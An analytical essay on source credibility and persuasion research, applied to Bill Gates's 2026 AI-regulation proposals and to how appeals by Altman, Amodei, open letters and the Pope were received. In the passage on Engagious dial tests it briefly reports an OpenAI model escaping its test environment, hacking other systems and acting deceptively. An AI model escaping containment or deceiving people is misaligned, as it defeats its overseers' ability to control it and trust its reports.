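In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed how a distrusted speaker could be persuasive. They gave students a newspaper interview about the powers of the courts. The speaker was a convicted criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, in some copies and a respected public official in others. Napolitano persuaded almost nobody when he wanted weaker courts, but he did about as well as the official when he wanted stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate that people trust speakers more when the speakers have nothing to gain.

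Napolitano had made a statement against interest, a claim that would hurt the speaker's own interests if people acted on it. Gates hopes being what Tech Brew called an "unlikely messenger" will give him a similar advantage. His token tax fits the comparison quite well, since it would probably raise costs for companies he is close to, but mandatory model review fits it less well.

The advantage also depends on what the audience thinks the speaker's interests are. Everyone could see what a criminal stood to lose from stronger courts. Gates's interests are less obvious, and someone who thinks he wants power over other people would expect him to propose a world organisation.

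In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how people reason about a speaker's credibility. Their participants read about a town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk its finances, or move gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked for industrial interests, and others that he had worked for environmental ones. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

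A lawyer defending a river was less persuasive when people could attribute his speech to his background or his audience. According to Wood, participants who attributed it to his environmental background considered him sincere but badly informed, while those who thought he was pleasing a friendly crowd considered him insincere. He was more persuasive when he had spent his career with industry, or when he spoke to workers whose jobs depended on the company.

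Wood noted that several earlier experiments had not produced the expected effect. In a 1968 experiment by Gary Koeske and William Crano, speakers who said what people expected lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers the audience knew nothing about. So Gates would gain something by surprising people, but a predictable speaker can also be reasonably persuasive.

Wood also thought surprise might stop helping if the message was too extreme. Muzafer Sherif and Hovland argued in 1961 that people reject positions very distant from their own. For someone who thinks AI is a useful office tool, a forecast that it will do most jobs may be too distant to accept from any speaker.

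### When the argument matters more than the speaker

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people rely less on the speaker when a subject concerns them. Her participants read a message containing two or six arguments from a speaker who seemed likable or unlikable. Among those who expected to discuss the subject at a later session, six arguments were more persuasive than two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss something else relied more on whether they liked the speaker.

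Gates's reputation should therefore matter most to people who read only a headline. A congressional aide who has to draft a bill on AI has reason to study his arguments. But Chaiken varied the speaker's likability, not honesty, and even a careful reader has to trust a speaker's honesty on facts that nobody else can confirm. Tech Brew reported that Gates believes bioterrorism is now about 50 times as great a risk as a natural pandemic. A reader who can't see the calculation behind that figure can only decide how far to trust his judgement.

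Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research in 2004 and concluded that credible speakers usually persuade more, with exceptions, such as when an audience already agrees with the message. Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell estimated in 1993 that differences between speakers explained about 9 per cent of the variation in people's responses, and differences in expertise about 16 per cent. They based those figures on studies with statistically significant results, so the true averages are probably lower.

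Gates has tried to make himself more credible by admitting that he may be a flawed messenger. Trial lawyers call this stealing thunder, which means revealing damaging facts before an opponent does. Communication researcher Michael Kotowski noted that studies of the tactic had often produced inconsistent findings, so it is unclear whether the admission won Gates much trust.

### Party loyalty as a shortcut

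People also judge a policy by who supports it. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students read about a generous or a strict welfare scheme. When the schemes had no party label, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed a scheme, they largely followed their own party, even if it backed the scheme they would otherwise have disliked. Most of them denied that the party's position had influenced them.

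The political scientist John Bullock found a weaker effect in 2011, when he gave participants fuller descriptions of the policies. The content influenced them at least as much as the party label did. Party loyalty seems to matter most when people know little else, as is usually the case when they first hear about an international AI agency.

AI had not yet become a strongly partisan subject by early 2026, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. However, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local officials supported regulation less than Democratic ones did in 2022 and 2023. The gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans supported government regulation too.

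A survey in Germany and the United States, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor of moderating what AI systems produce than others were. Their views matched those of their parties' leaders. Leaders may have persuaded their voters, but voters may also have chosen parties that already agreed with them, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

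Gates holds no office, but many Americans probably associate him with the Democrats. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he had given about $50 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris for president. Cohen's results suggest that if Republican leaders attacked his plan by name, some voters would reject ideas they might have accepted from someone else.

### Experiments with AI messages

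Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary who delivers a message about AI while keeping the words the same. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is the fullest. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four messages or to a control group that read nothing. The messages described AI as good or bad for the environment and came from a scientist or a journalist.

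Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered the rating by 28.4 points when a scientist delivered it and 30.4 points when a journalist did. The positive message raised it by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the journalist. The messenger affected only one of the outcomes the researchers measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI.

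The content of the messages also changed support for regulation, though less. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies averaged about 42, and the negative messages together raised it by 5.4 points. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither messenger had much to gain, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to a billionaire with AI investments.

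Zhang came closer to that question in April 2026 with an experiment on 635 Chinese adults. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how each person spent 40 seconds on a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including scientists, the government, AI companies and an AI system. The data release doesn't report which source people believed. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more between any two sources (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread).

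In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned some people that a chatbot was politically biased before they talked with it. Those who received the stronger warning rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the control group did. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans and found that saying an AI had written them did not make them less persuasive. Together, the studies suggest that people care more about whether a speaker is biased than about whether it is a human or an AI. The comparison is loose because the first figure reflects how persuasive people said the chatbot was, not how much their views changed, and neither study directly shows how people treat a human speaker.

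Endorsements may be more persuasive when they come from a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists increased support for beneficial uses of AI. A scientific panel might therefore help Gates's cause more than another interview with him, although the messages tested promoted AI rather than limits on it.

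The most relevant evidence on technology leaders is also the least rigorous. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of liberal and conservative Americans, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

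For the August round, the firm replaced the three executives' warnings with a real event, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The new script worked much better. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But the two rounds used different people, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the improvement may have had several causes. The result suggests a problem for any famous person who warns about AI, because listeners treated the executives' warnings as conjecture and took an actual case more seriously.

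*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports little strong evidence that heavy news coverage of warnings by authority figures increased public interest in AI regulation in the years after ChatGPT appeared. Interest might have been even lower without the warnings, but they clearly did not start a mass movement.

Researchers could run a better test of Gates's credibility cheaply. They could give several thousand people the same passage from his August essay, attributed at random to Gates, a university scientist, a current AI executive or nobody, and measure their support for a world organisation immediately and again a month later.

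### How far a warning should move a listener

While experiments show how people react to speakers, probability theory can show how they ought to, if they know how often a speaker would give a warning when it was true and when it was false.

Suppose a listener thinks a grave risk has a 30 per cent chance of being real. A speaker with no stake in the matter would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is real in 300, and the speaker warns in 240. In the other 700, the speaker gives 140 false alarms. Of the 380 warnings, 240 are correct, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 30 to about 63 per cent.

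Another speaker benefits from alarm, and warns 90 per cent of the time when the risk is real and 60 per cent when it is not. That produces 270 correct warnings and 420 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the risk to only about 39 per cent. A third speaker would lose by warning, and does so 50 per cent of the time when the risk is real and 5 per cent when it is not. This speaker fails to warn of many real risks, but a warning from them deserves far more weight.

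| Speaker | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

How much a warning should change a listener's estimate of a danger depends on the ratio between how often the speaker warns when the danger is real and how often the speaker warns when it is not. A biased speaker warns too readily when there is no danger, which brings the two rates closer together. Ignorance has the same effect, because someone who cannot tell a real risk from an imaginary one will warn equally often in both cases. A warning from that person should not change the listener's estimate, however honest the person is.

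Gates does not fit neatly into any row. He has ties to companies that would lose from some of his proposals, which makes him look like the third speaker. But a campaign about AI also brings him attention, influence and a new subject to discuss after months of scandal. A listener who thought him equally likely to be the first or the second speaker should average the rates for those two, which gives 85 and 40 per cent. His warning would then raise the listener's estimate from 30 to about 48 per cent.

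How much weight a warning from Gates deserves also depends on its subject. He has talked about terrorists and engineered viruses since at least 2017, so people should expect him to raise biological danger whatever the latest AI models can do. On jobs and loss of control, he was reassuring in 2023 and early 2024. Because he was willing to say then that things were fine, his change of mind is more informative and deserves more weight than his repeated warnings about biological danger, though those may still be justified.

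Gates's warning may not be independent of other people's, either, because he talks to many of the people who are already worried about AI. If two disinterested speakers with the 80 and 20 per cent rates reached their conclusions separately, their two warnings would raise the estimate to about 87 per cent. If one was repeating the other, the estimate should stay near 63 per cent. Listeners should therefore not treat Gates's warning as entirely separate evidence.

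### Whom people trust on AI

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Slightly more, 62 per cent, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Scientists have more credibility. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, published the survey. For guidance on AI safety, respondents trusted sources including university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profit groups and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody.

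The pollsters also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked ahead of technology companies, which came fourth. The result is encouraging for Gates's idea of an international body, provided scientists have a large part in it, but not very encouraging for anyone who speaks as a former technology executive.

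Bryson Gillette tested whether people knew what AI could already do. Those with the lowest scores were most likely to want technology companies to decide, and they trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The sixth of adults who favoured developing expert-level AI under current conditions, 45 per cent of whom were Republicans, also tended to favour the companies. These results come from an advocacy group's survey that described the risks of advanced AI in some detail in its questions, which may have made people more cautious.

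Distrust extends to the countries that would have to lead any world organisation. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 per cent trusted China, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union. A body that looked like an American or Chinese project would face distrust from the start in much of the world.

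### What has damaged Gates's reputation

Gates was once among the most admired people in the world. In a ranking that covered dozens of countries, the polling company YouGov placed him first among men for 2019 and second, behind Barack Obama, in the next two editions. His foundation's work on vaccines and disease probably helped him.

The same work made him a target of false stories during the COVID-19 pandemic, including that he had planned the outbreak or wanted to use vaccines to put tracking chips in people. In May 2020 a Yahoo News/YouGov poll found that 44 per cent of Republicans and 19 per cent of Democrats believed the story about microchips.

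The stories gave real events a sinister meaning. Gates had warned in a popular 2015 talk that the world was not ready for a pandemic. In October 2019 his foundation helped host an exercise about a fictional coronavirus. It had also paid for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a dye that could store a vaccination record under the skin, readable by a modified phone camera. The dye could not transmit anything or track anyone, and COVID-19 vaccines contained neither the dye nor a chip.

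Those beliefs may have faded since, but they matter for his AI proposals. A person who still half believes them may see Gates's call for a new global body to monitor dangerous technology as confirmation, and disclosing his finances would not ease that suspicion. The partisan gap also suggests that Republicans would resist the plan more if it came from Gates than if it came from a little-known scientist.

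Gates's contacts with Jeffrey Epstein have hurt him in a different way because they were real. Gates met Epstein several times from 2011, after Epstein's 2008 conviction in Florida for sex offences involving a minor. Gates has said they discussed raising money for charity. After the release of Epstein's files in early 2026, Gates denied wrongdoing and said "I was foolish", according to a headline that accompanied ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026).

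The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Gates answered every question members of the House Oversight Committee asked him in June. He told the New York Times afterwards that people understood "what I did do, what I didn't do". The newspaper added that his 2021 divorce and disclosures about his infidelity had also badly damaged his reputation, and that he called all of these his own mistakes. In August he acknowledged to Axios that his relationship with Epstein, a "huge mistake", could affect how much weight people gave his views on AI, according to Tech Brew.

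People can reasonably think less of Gates's judgement because he kept meeting Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. But those meetings seem a weak reason to change one's estimate of what an AI model can do with a virus, since they give Gates no financial motive to exaggerate and make him no more or less knowledgeable about software. Audiences do not always separate the two questions, and a reporter may spend half of a short interview with Gates on Epstein.

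The well-known polls about Gates predate the 2026 disclosures, so they cannot show how much those disclosures damaged his reputation. They also measured general admiration or belief in a conspiracy theory, not trust in his views on particular subjects. A person can dislike Gates and still think he understands computers, or admire his charity and doubt his forecasts about work.

### People can distrust the speaker and support the policy

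Support for AI rules is high even though trust in technology companies is low. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among Democrats and Republicans, while independents slightly preferred rules like those for medicines.

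Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether trust is linked to support for AI regulation. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Most respondents agreed that AI requires regulation. This view was not significantly linked to trust in technology firms, trust in government or political ideology. People who considered AI very risky, or knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation.

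The two researchers also showed participants pairs of invented proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that put it first about 56 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for those that put innovation first. They also preferred government control and international rules to the alternatives, but by only about 3 percentage points each. The preference for international rules was stronger for proposals about warfare than for those about work or policing.

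The national differences are less favorable to Gates's plan. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese participants preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for the international part of his plan thus seems weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to it. Views on self-regulation also varied. Brazilians slightly preferred to leave authority with technology firms, and people in India and South Africa were undecided.

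Engagious similarly found that participants in its American focus groups supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the phrase "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement for that reason. A few focus groups are not enough to establish how common that view is, but it could make Gates's idea appeal to people who dislike him.

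A weakness of polls like these is that respondents can support a rule without paying higher prices, giving up a useful free model or choosing between AI policy and other priorities when they vote. Support might fall once opponents explain those trade-offs or party leaders take sides.

Most people already think AI should have rules, so Gates does not need to persuade them of that. His reputation may matter more to a senator deciding whether to appear with him, or to an opponent who wants to attack the plan by linking it to him. A scientist without a technology fortune would probably be better at persuading American and Chinese citizens who are unsure about giving authority to an international body.

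## How Gates and other technology leaders were received when they asked for AI rules

Gates's August essay drew published replies within hours. Some addressed his account of the danger, some his remedies, and some mainly Gates himself. The easiest replies to find come from commentators, academics and politicians. These show what people objected to but not how common each objection was, because they are not a representative sample.

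### Replies to the diagnosis and the remedies

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates "has the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Etzioni was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Paul Allen funded. He could accept a tax on robots that replace workers, but he compared a token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it would measure effort rather than lost jobs. He also feared that Americans would switch to Chinese models if only American tokens were taxed.

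A government could limit that switching by taxing what customers buy, even from foreign sellers, as many countries do with digital services. But the tax would still miss companies that run a free Chinese model on their own machines, so Etzioni's objection is hardest to answer for open models.

He also opposed new agencies in the United States and wanted existing ones to adopt the right policies. He said that waiting for new institutions conflicts with Gates's statement that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly". He has a point about speed, since a new agency can take years to staff. But an existing agency can only use the powers Congress has given it, and none has clear power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

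Mark Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, rejected Gates's diagnosis as well. Mills, who has written a book about the technology boom he expects this decade, accepts that AI is an epochal shift but denies that it will cause mass unemployment. He cites the economist David Autor as saying that about 60 per cent of the kinds of job that existed around 1950 have since disappeared, yet unemployment has come nowhere near 60 per cent. This differs slightly from Autor's best-known finding, that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. That finding still supports Mills's view that economies create new work, but it describes a change over 78 years, and Gates is worried about the next ten.

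Mills's better example of fast change is the car industry, where the labour needed to build a car fell nearly fourfold between 1910 and 1930. Car workers did well anyway because American factories made more than twenty times as many cars in 1929 as in 1910. The main question is whether demand for what AI produces will grow like that. People bought far more cars once they were cheap, but an insurer that processes claims four times as fast will not receive four times as many. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates also expects AI to spread across the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to absorb workers from another, a prediction that the history of a single industry can't test.

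Mills argues that technology, not the tax code, leads businesses to replace people, and Gates's own example of a cheap robot mostly supports that argument.

Bryson doubts that AI differs from earlier technologies as much as Gates says. She mentions a European Central Bank researcher who has so far found no evidence that generative AI is a break from the internet rather than a continuation of it. She also thinks governments should tax the people who make money from robots, because robots themselves are "uncountable".

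Her most original objection is to Human Reserved. She writes that the care workers whose jobs Gates wants to protect are "literally breaking their backs", and that reserving such work could create an underclass with permanently bad jobs. She would instead reserve responsibility for people, so that a human answers for every organisation, whatever machines it uses. Gates could reply that a carer in a reserved job could still use a lifting machine, but he would then have to say how much of the job the machine may do.

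Bryson adds that most countries have already started on the institutions Gates wants, and that pretending otherwise makes their work less effective. Gates's claim that there is no plan seems too broad for the European Union, which has a large AI law, and for China, whose rules on AI companions he praises, though it fits the United States better.

Alexander, who writes about AI and universities, was more interested in which ideas might be adopted. He thought the robot tax had the best chance because it would appeal to voters anxious about AI and to governments with deficits. Etzioni's partial support is a small sign that Alexander may be right.

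The Boston Global Forum welcomed the essay warmly but complained about enforcement. It also asked whether the world organisation could stop governments from misusing AI when the United States and China are rivals whose citizens have very different powers to check their own governments. Few other replies examined the organisation in detail. The taxes drew more argument, perhaps because commentators could picture them more easily.

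### Replies to Gates himself

Dragu introduced Gates to readers of The New American as a software tycoon who "moonlit as an alarmist climatologist and vaccinologist". The phrase links his warning about AI to causes many of the magazine's readers already dislike. Cliff Potts of WPS News also wrote mostly about Gates's record, though he took the danger to jobs seriously.

Others thought the essay deserved attention because Gates wrote it. A podcast from the law firm Paul Weiss, recorded two days after the essay appeared, said its most notable feature was its author. Alexander found Gates worth reading because his wealth and contacts make his views a guide to what other powerful people may be thinking. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* credited Gates with writing an essay that did not read like a sales pitch, and contrasted it with the manifestos of AI executives who end up recommending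 their own companies.

After one of Gates's essays in 2023, Elon Musk wrote that Gates's understanding of AI had been limited in their early meetings and "still is", according to Fortune.

### What politicians said

In late September, Gates said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". WFMD's *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026), a Fox News story, quotes the Texas Republican senator John Cornyn calling this "incredibly irresponsible". He worried that frightened voters would demand rules that helped a few leading AI companies and shut out smaller ones, the familiar charge of regulatory capture. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, replied that some people in the industry had put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent and the subject needed serious attention. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said her worry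 was Republican leaders who would let AI companies do as they liked.

The three senators' answers followed party lines fairly closely. They responded to one alarming phrase from a television interview, and none discussed what Gates proposes. Such phrasing lets opponents attack the number without addressing the plan.

Gates's December letter gives politicians something more specific to respond to. Fried called it a rare request for specific domestic legislation from a man whose political work had mostly concerned subjects such as global health. The letter appeared on a Friday, and the first day's coverage mainly summarised it. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders urged the country to treat AI as a national emergency, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause in developing the most dangerous systems.

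| Who replied | On Gates | On the danger | On the remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etzioni | No complaint | Largely agrees | Accepts a robot tax, opposes a token tax and new US agencies |
| Bryson | Suspects he helps the generative AI industry | Agrees on crime, weapons and children, doubts that AI is a break with the past | Would tax owners and reserve responsibility, not jobs |
| Mills | Thinks inventors predict badly | Rejects mass unemployment | Opposes the taxes |
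| Alexander | Thinks his influence makes him worth reading | Takes it as a summary of known worries | Expects a robot tax first |
| Boston Global Forum | Welcomes him | Agrees | Wants enforcement added |
| Cornyn | Accuses him of fearmongering | Calls the warning irresponsible | Fears rules that favour big companies |

### Sam Altman's request for a licence

Many technology leaders have asked for AI rules, some of them before Gates. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above some level of ability and withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. A few days later, he and his OpenAI colleagues published a proposal for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

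Altman told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but his company would have been among the first to need a licence and among the best able to get one. The senators were friendly. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman answered that he loved his current job. Critics suspected a plan to keep out competitors, although OpenAI's international proposal would have exempted smaller companies and open-source projects from licences and audits.

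That September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, invited Altman, Gates, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and others to a closed meeting. Fortune (2023) reported that he hoped to pass a bipartisan law within a year. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Agreeing to that was easy, because each person could imagine a different law. Some senators disliked the guest list, and Josh Hawley complained about a gathering of monopolists, according to Confino (2023).

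No licensing agency followed, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Schumer's working group published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says little came of it and that Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office.

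By then Altman had changed his position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to thezvi's newsletter post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Tech Policy Press reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked European-style rules at the same hearing and planned a bill to remove barriers to AI. Altman may have come to think licensing was a mistake, but he was also speaking to a government that no longer wanted it.

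Altman changed his position again on 30 November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe a memo in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ask for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control. Legislators who remember both earlier hearings have some reason to wait and see whether this position lasts.

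### Two open letters

The pause letter of March 2023, which Gates opposed, called for AI laboratories to agree to a six-month pause and for governments to impose one if they did not. This was a simpler request than a new agency. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including prominent AI researchers who had no company to promote.

Musk was the most famous signatory, and his stake was easy to criticize. He had co-founded OpenAI and then fallen out with it, and he had registered a new company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. A six-month pause for the leading AI companies would have helped a newcomer. But his motives do not explain why the academics signed, and his involvement did not make the pause more or less sensible.

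No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company might have complied for a while with little disruption, but it made no promise. The letter helped make extreme risks from AI a respectable subject, and the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park that November. ChatGPT's sudden popularity and other scientists' warnings had the same effect in the same months, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

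In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. This request is more modest than a pause, because governments could develop the tools before deciding whether to use them.

The signatories had more to lose than most people who sign letters. Many AI employees hold shares in their companies, and those shares might lose value if the industry slowed down. Employees also know things about their companies' systems that outsiders don't. But each signatory risked little by adding a name to a list of 1,100, and an industry-wide slowdown would hurt an employee less than one at their company alone.

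In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic titled his own appeal *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The wording suggests that the employees influenced him or at least gave him a useful phrase, though he and they may have drawn on the same discussions inside the company. The letter was addressed to the government, but its clearest effect may have been on the people who run AI companies.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

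Amodei published his appeal on 12 September, in a week when Congress was already alarmed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that warnings from people at Anthropic that AI could end humanity had prompted calls for urgent action. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the general direction.

The White House was hostile at first. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. Fifteen days after Trump's post, he and the executives signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and said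 some of its steps might eventually become law. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

So Amodei had asked for government oversight and got a promise of self-regulation, the arrangement Gates had rejected a month earlier.

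Amodei tried again on 30 November with a more detailed plan. VandeHei and Allen list its main parts: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote.

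David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". He said the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that critics similarly suspect the safety campaign is meant to push aside American companies that favour open-source models.

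Sacks is right about how fixed costs work. Whether they would hurt small companies depends on which models the law covers. If it applied only to frontier models, a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would pay nothing, but the law would also not cover small models that people can download and alter to do harm. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-ups he worries about. That doesn't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute Amodei's.

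Critics on the left suspected a different motive. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. They also suggest that governments could use existing laws. An agreed slowdown would let both companies spend less without falling behind each other, but it could also lower the price of their shares just as they prepare to go public.

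Gates says that executives hide their fears to protect their fundraising, while Wimbish and Dayen suspect that they announce their fears for financial reasons. If the same motive can explain both silence and alarm, listeners learn little from knowing that executives want money. Actions that companies take at the expense of their own business are better evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice, though a small one compared with what the plan would require.

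Anthropic's standing in Washington had meanwhile suffered. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials were angry because Amodei attended the September meeting without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

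Anthropic then circulated a draft AI safety bill that defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths and would have overridden state laws, a step the company had generally opposed. One of its senior policy staff later withdrew parts of the bill. Officials distrusted Anthropic more afterwards, but it is unclear from this episode whether the company's conduct or the bill's text was responsible, because problems with both arose in the same month.

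### A voice from outside the industry

Pope Leo XIV neither sells AI nor competes with anyone who does. According to the Boston Global Forum, he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. An encyclical is a formal letter on Catholic teaching and has no legal force outside the Church.

The encyclical was received differently from the executives' plans. Gates welcomed it, and the Boston Global Forum plans to take its own proposed constitution for AI to Rome in early 2027. Nobody could plausibly accuse the Pope of trying to burden rival start-ups, and his advice would not raise the value of his investments in the way critics suspect Gates's would. He does have an interest in the Church's moral influence, and people who reject that influence may discount what he says.

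His letter has produced no AI law either, though that is a slightly unfair test because an encyclical sets out principles, not legislation. The nearest precedent is Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, which appeared in June 2015, six months before governments adopted the Paris climate agreement. Supporters often credit it with helping the talks, but the governments that mattered most, the United States and China, had already announced a joint climate deal in November 2014.

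| Appeal | Speaker's stake | Response | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, 2023: licences and a nuclear-style agency | His company would need a licence and could afford one | Friendly senators, suspicion of a plan to limit competition | No agency. Biden's reporting rules came later, and Trump cancelled them |
| Pause letter, 2023: stop the largest training runs for six months | Musk was starting a rival company; many academics had no such stake | Wide publicity, rejection by Gates and others | No pause, but more attention to extreme risks |
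| Employees, July 2026: tools to pace automated AI research | Jobs and shares in AI companies | Amodei used similar language in September | No binding rule |
| Amodei, September and November 2026: government oversight, then audits, waiting periods and power to block models | Anthropic could afford compliance but would also have to slow down | Support from rival executives, "regulatory capture" from Sacks | A voluntary commitment |
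| Pope Leo XIV, May 2026: moral principles for AI | No commercial stake | Praise from Gates and the Boston Global Forum | No law, and no bill to vote on |
| Gates, August and December 2026: a world organisation, then seven steps for Congress | Ties to Microsoft and other investments | Mixed, with more argument about taxes than about the world organisation | None yet; the letter is one day old |

### Why some proposals get further than others

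None of these appeals has produced a binding federal law or an international inspectorate, but California has enacted a state law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Musk supported the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

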